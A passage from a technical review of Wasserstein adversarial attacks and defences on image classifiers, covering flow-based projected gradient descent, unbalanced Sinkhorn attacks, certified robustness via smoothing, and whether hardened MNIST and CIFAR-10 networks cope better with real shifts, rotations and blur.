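Steps along the sign of the gradient waste budget on unimportant pixels, as FGSM did in the comparison with Partial Sinkhorn. Larger steps also slow the Sinkhorn iterations, and steps above 8% caused numerical problems.

### Flows between neighbouring pixels

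If distance on the grid is the number of horizontal and vertical steps, a chain of moves between neighbours can replace a long move without changing the total distance. A plan then only has to record the net flow across each border between two pixels, as in the three-pixel example. Building on work by Ling and Okada, Levine and Feizi proved in 2019 that the pixel-mass distance is the smallest possible sum of absolute flows. A 28 by 28 image needs 1,512 flows, one per border, whereas a full plan has 614,656 entries.

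In *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021) ran projected gradient descent on the flows. After each step, they projected back to flows whose absolute changes sum to at most δ and which leave no pixel negative. For any flow, this sum is an upper bound on the distance, so the attack can't exceed its budget. They called it the "Wasserstein Projected Gradient Descent Attack", which is easy to confuse with the W-PGD that Bai and colleagues published two years later.

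With at most 30 iterations for each attack, theirs was about 160 times faster than projected Sinkhorn and needed perturbations about 1.2 times as large. They say they hadn't yet evaluated it thoroughly. Projected Sinkhorn was also a weak baseline, which makes their attack look better by comparison. Hu and colleagues fooled a standard MNIST network with an average budget of 0.135, while projected Sinkhorn needed 0.443. The flow projection stops pixels from going below zero but doesn't limit how high they can go, so it doesn't solve the problem of white pixels.

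Flows have been more useful for proving that no attack exists. The image is a linear function of the flows, so a network that takes flows as input is the original network with a different first layer. Any method that certifies a network against changes with a limited sum can therefore also certify it against limited movement of pixel mass. Levine and Feizi used this for *Wasserstein smoothing*, which adds random noise to the flows and classifies the result. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) adapts both the attack and this defence from images to time series. Wegel and colleagues instead ran an existing verification program on a three-layer MNIST network and got certified budgets about four times as large as with smoothing. Their approach scales badly with network depth, which doesn't affect smoothing.

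### Letting the total brightness change

Subramanyam, in *Sinkhorn Adversarial Attack and Defense*, drops the rule that both images must have the same mass. In this *unbalanced* version the rows and columns of the plan need only be close to x and z, and a penalty grows with the mismatch:

$$\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}P_{ij}+\eta\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\log P_{ij}+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(P\mathbf 1\,\|\,x)+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(P^\top\mathbf 1\,\|\,z).$$

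P**1** and Pᵀ**1** are the row and column sums, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The attack took 3.2 minutes to break a standard MNIST network completely, while Hu and colleagues' attack took 43 minutes on the same hardware.

The benefit of that speed is hard to judge. Subramanyam acknowledges that the unbalanced distance isn't comparable with the earlier ones, so the two attacks were not solving the same problem. The budget of 0.2 is used only as a stopping rule for the plan's cost, while changes in brightness are penalized separately. The attack can therefore use the loophole that Hu and colleagues had closed, though it incurs a penalty for doing so.

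The paper's comparison of attacks doesn't settle the matter either. It lists accuracies of 0.0% for Wong and colleagues' attack, 4.66% for Hu and colleagues' attack, and 1.7% for the new attack. But another table gives the first two figures as the accuracies, under Subramanyam's attack, of networks that those groups had hardened. The update for z also needs checking before anyone reimplements the method, because it adds a positive amount to every pixel, while setting the derivative of the printed objective to zero would subtract that amount.

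### Does resistance carry over to real shifts?

The main argument for pixel-mass distance was that it suits the changes images undergo in practice, such as shifts, rotations and blurring. If so, a network hardened against the attack should handle those changes better. Hu and colleagues tested this prediction on networks hardened against their own attack.

| Change | MNIST, standard | MNIST, hardened | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, hardened |
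|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 92.8% | 94.8% | 84.4% |
| Shift by 10% of the width | 85.8% | 82.3% | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| Rotation by 20° | 91.9% | 79.1% | 64.1% | 70.6% |
| Blur, 3 pixels wide | 98.6% | 88.0% | 35.1% | 69.5% |

They count only blurring on CIFAR-10 as a success, although the hardened network also did better there on the larger rotation. In most other cases, hardening made the results worse. Subramanyam likewise found little benefit for shifts and rotations in tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

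The budgets partly explain this. A one-pixel shift has a Wasserstein distance of about 1, and the hardened CIFAR-10 network's worst-case accuracy had already fallen to 52% at a budget of 100 divided by the number of pixels, or about 0.1. A ball big enough to contain an ordinary shift also contains a vast number of stranger rearrangements, and training has to deal with all of them. Hu and colleagues suggest requiring neighbouring brightness to move in similar directions, as it does in a shift or a lens distortion. The natural constraint, a limit on the variance of the moves, isn't convex, so none of the projections above could enforce it. Local transport is another obstacle, because with 5 by 5 neighbourhoods no brightness can move more than two pixels in any direction.
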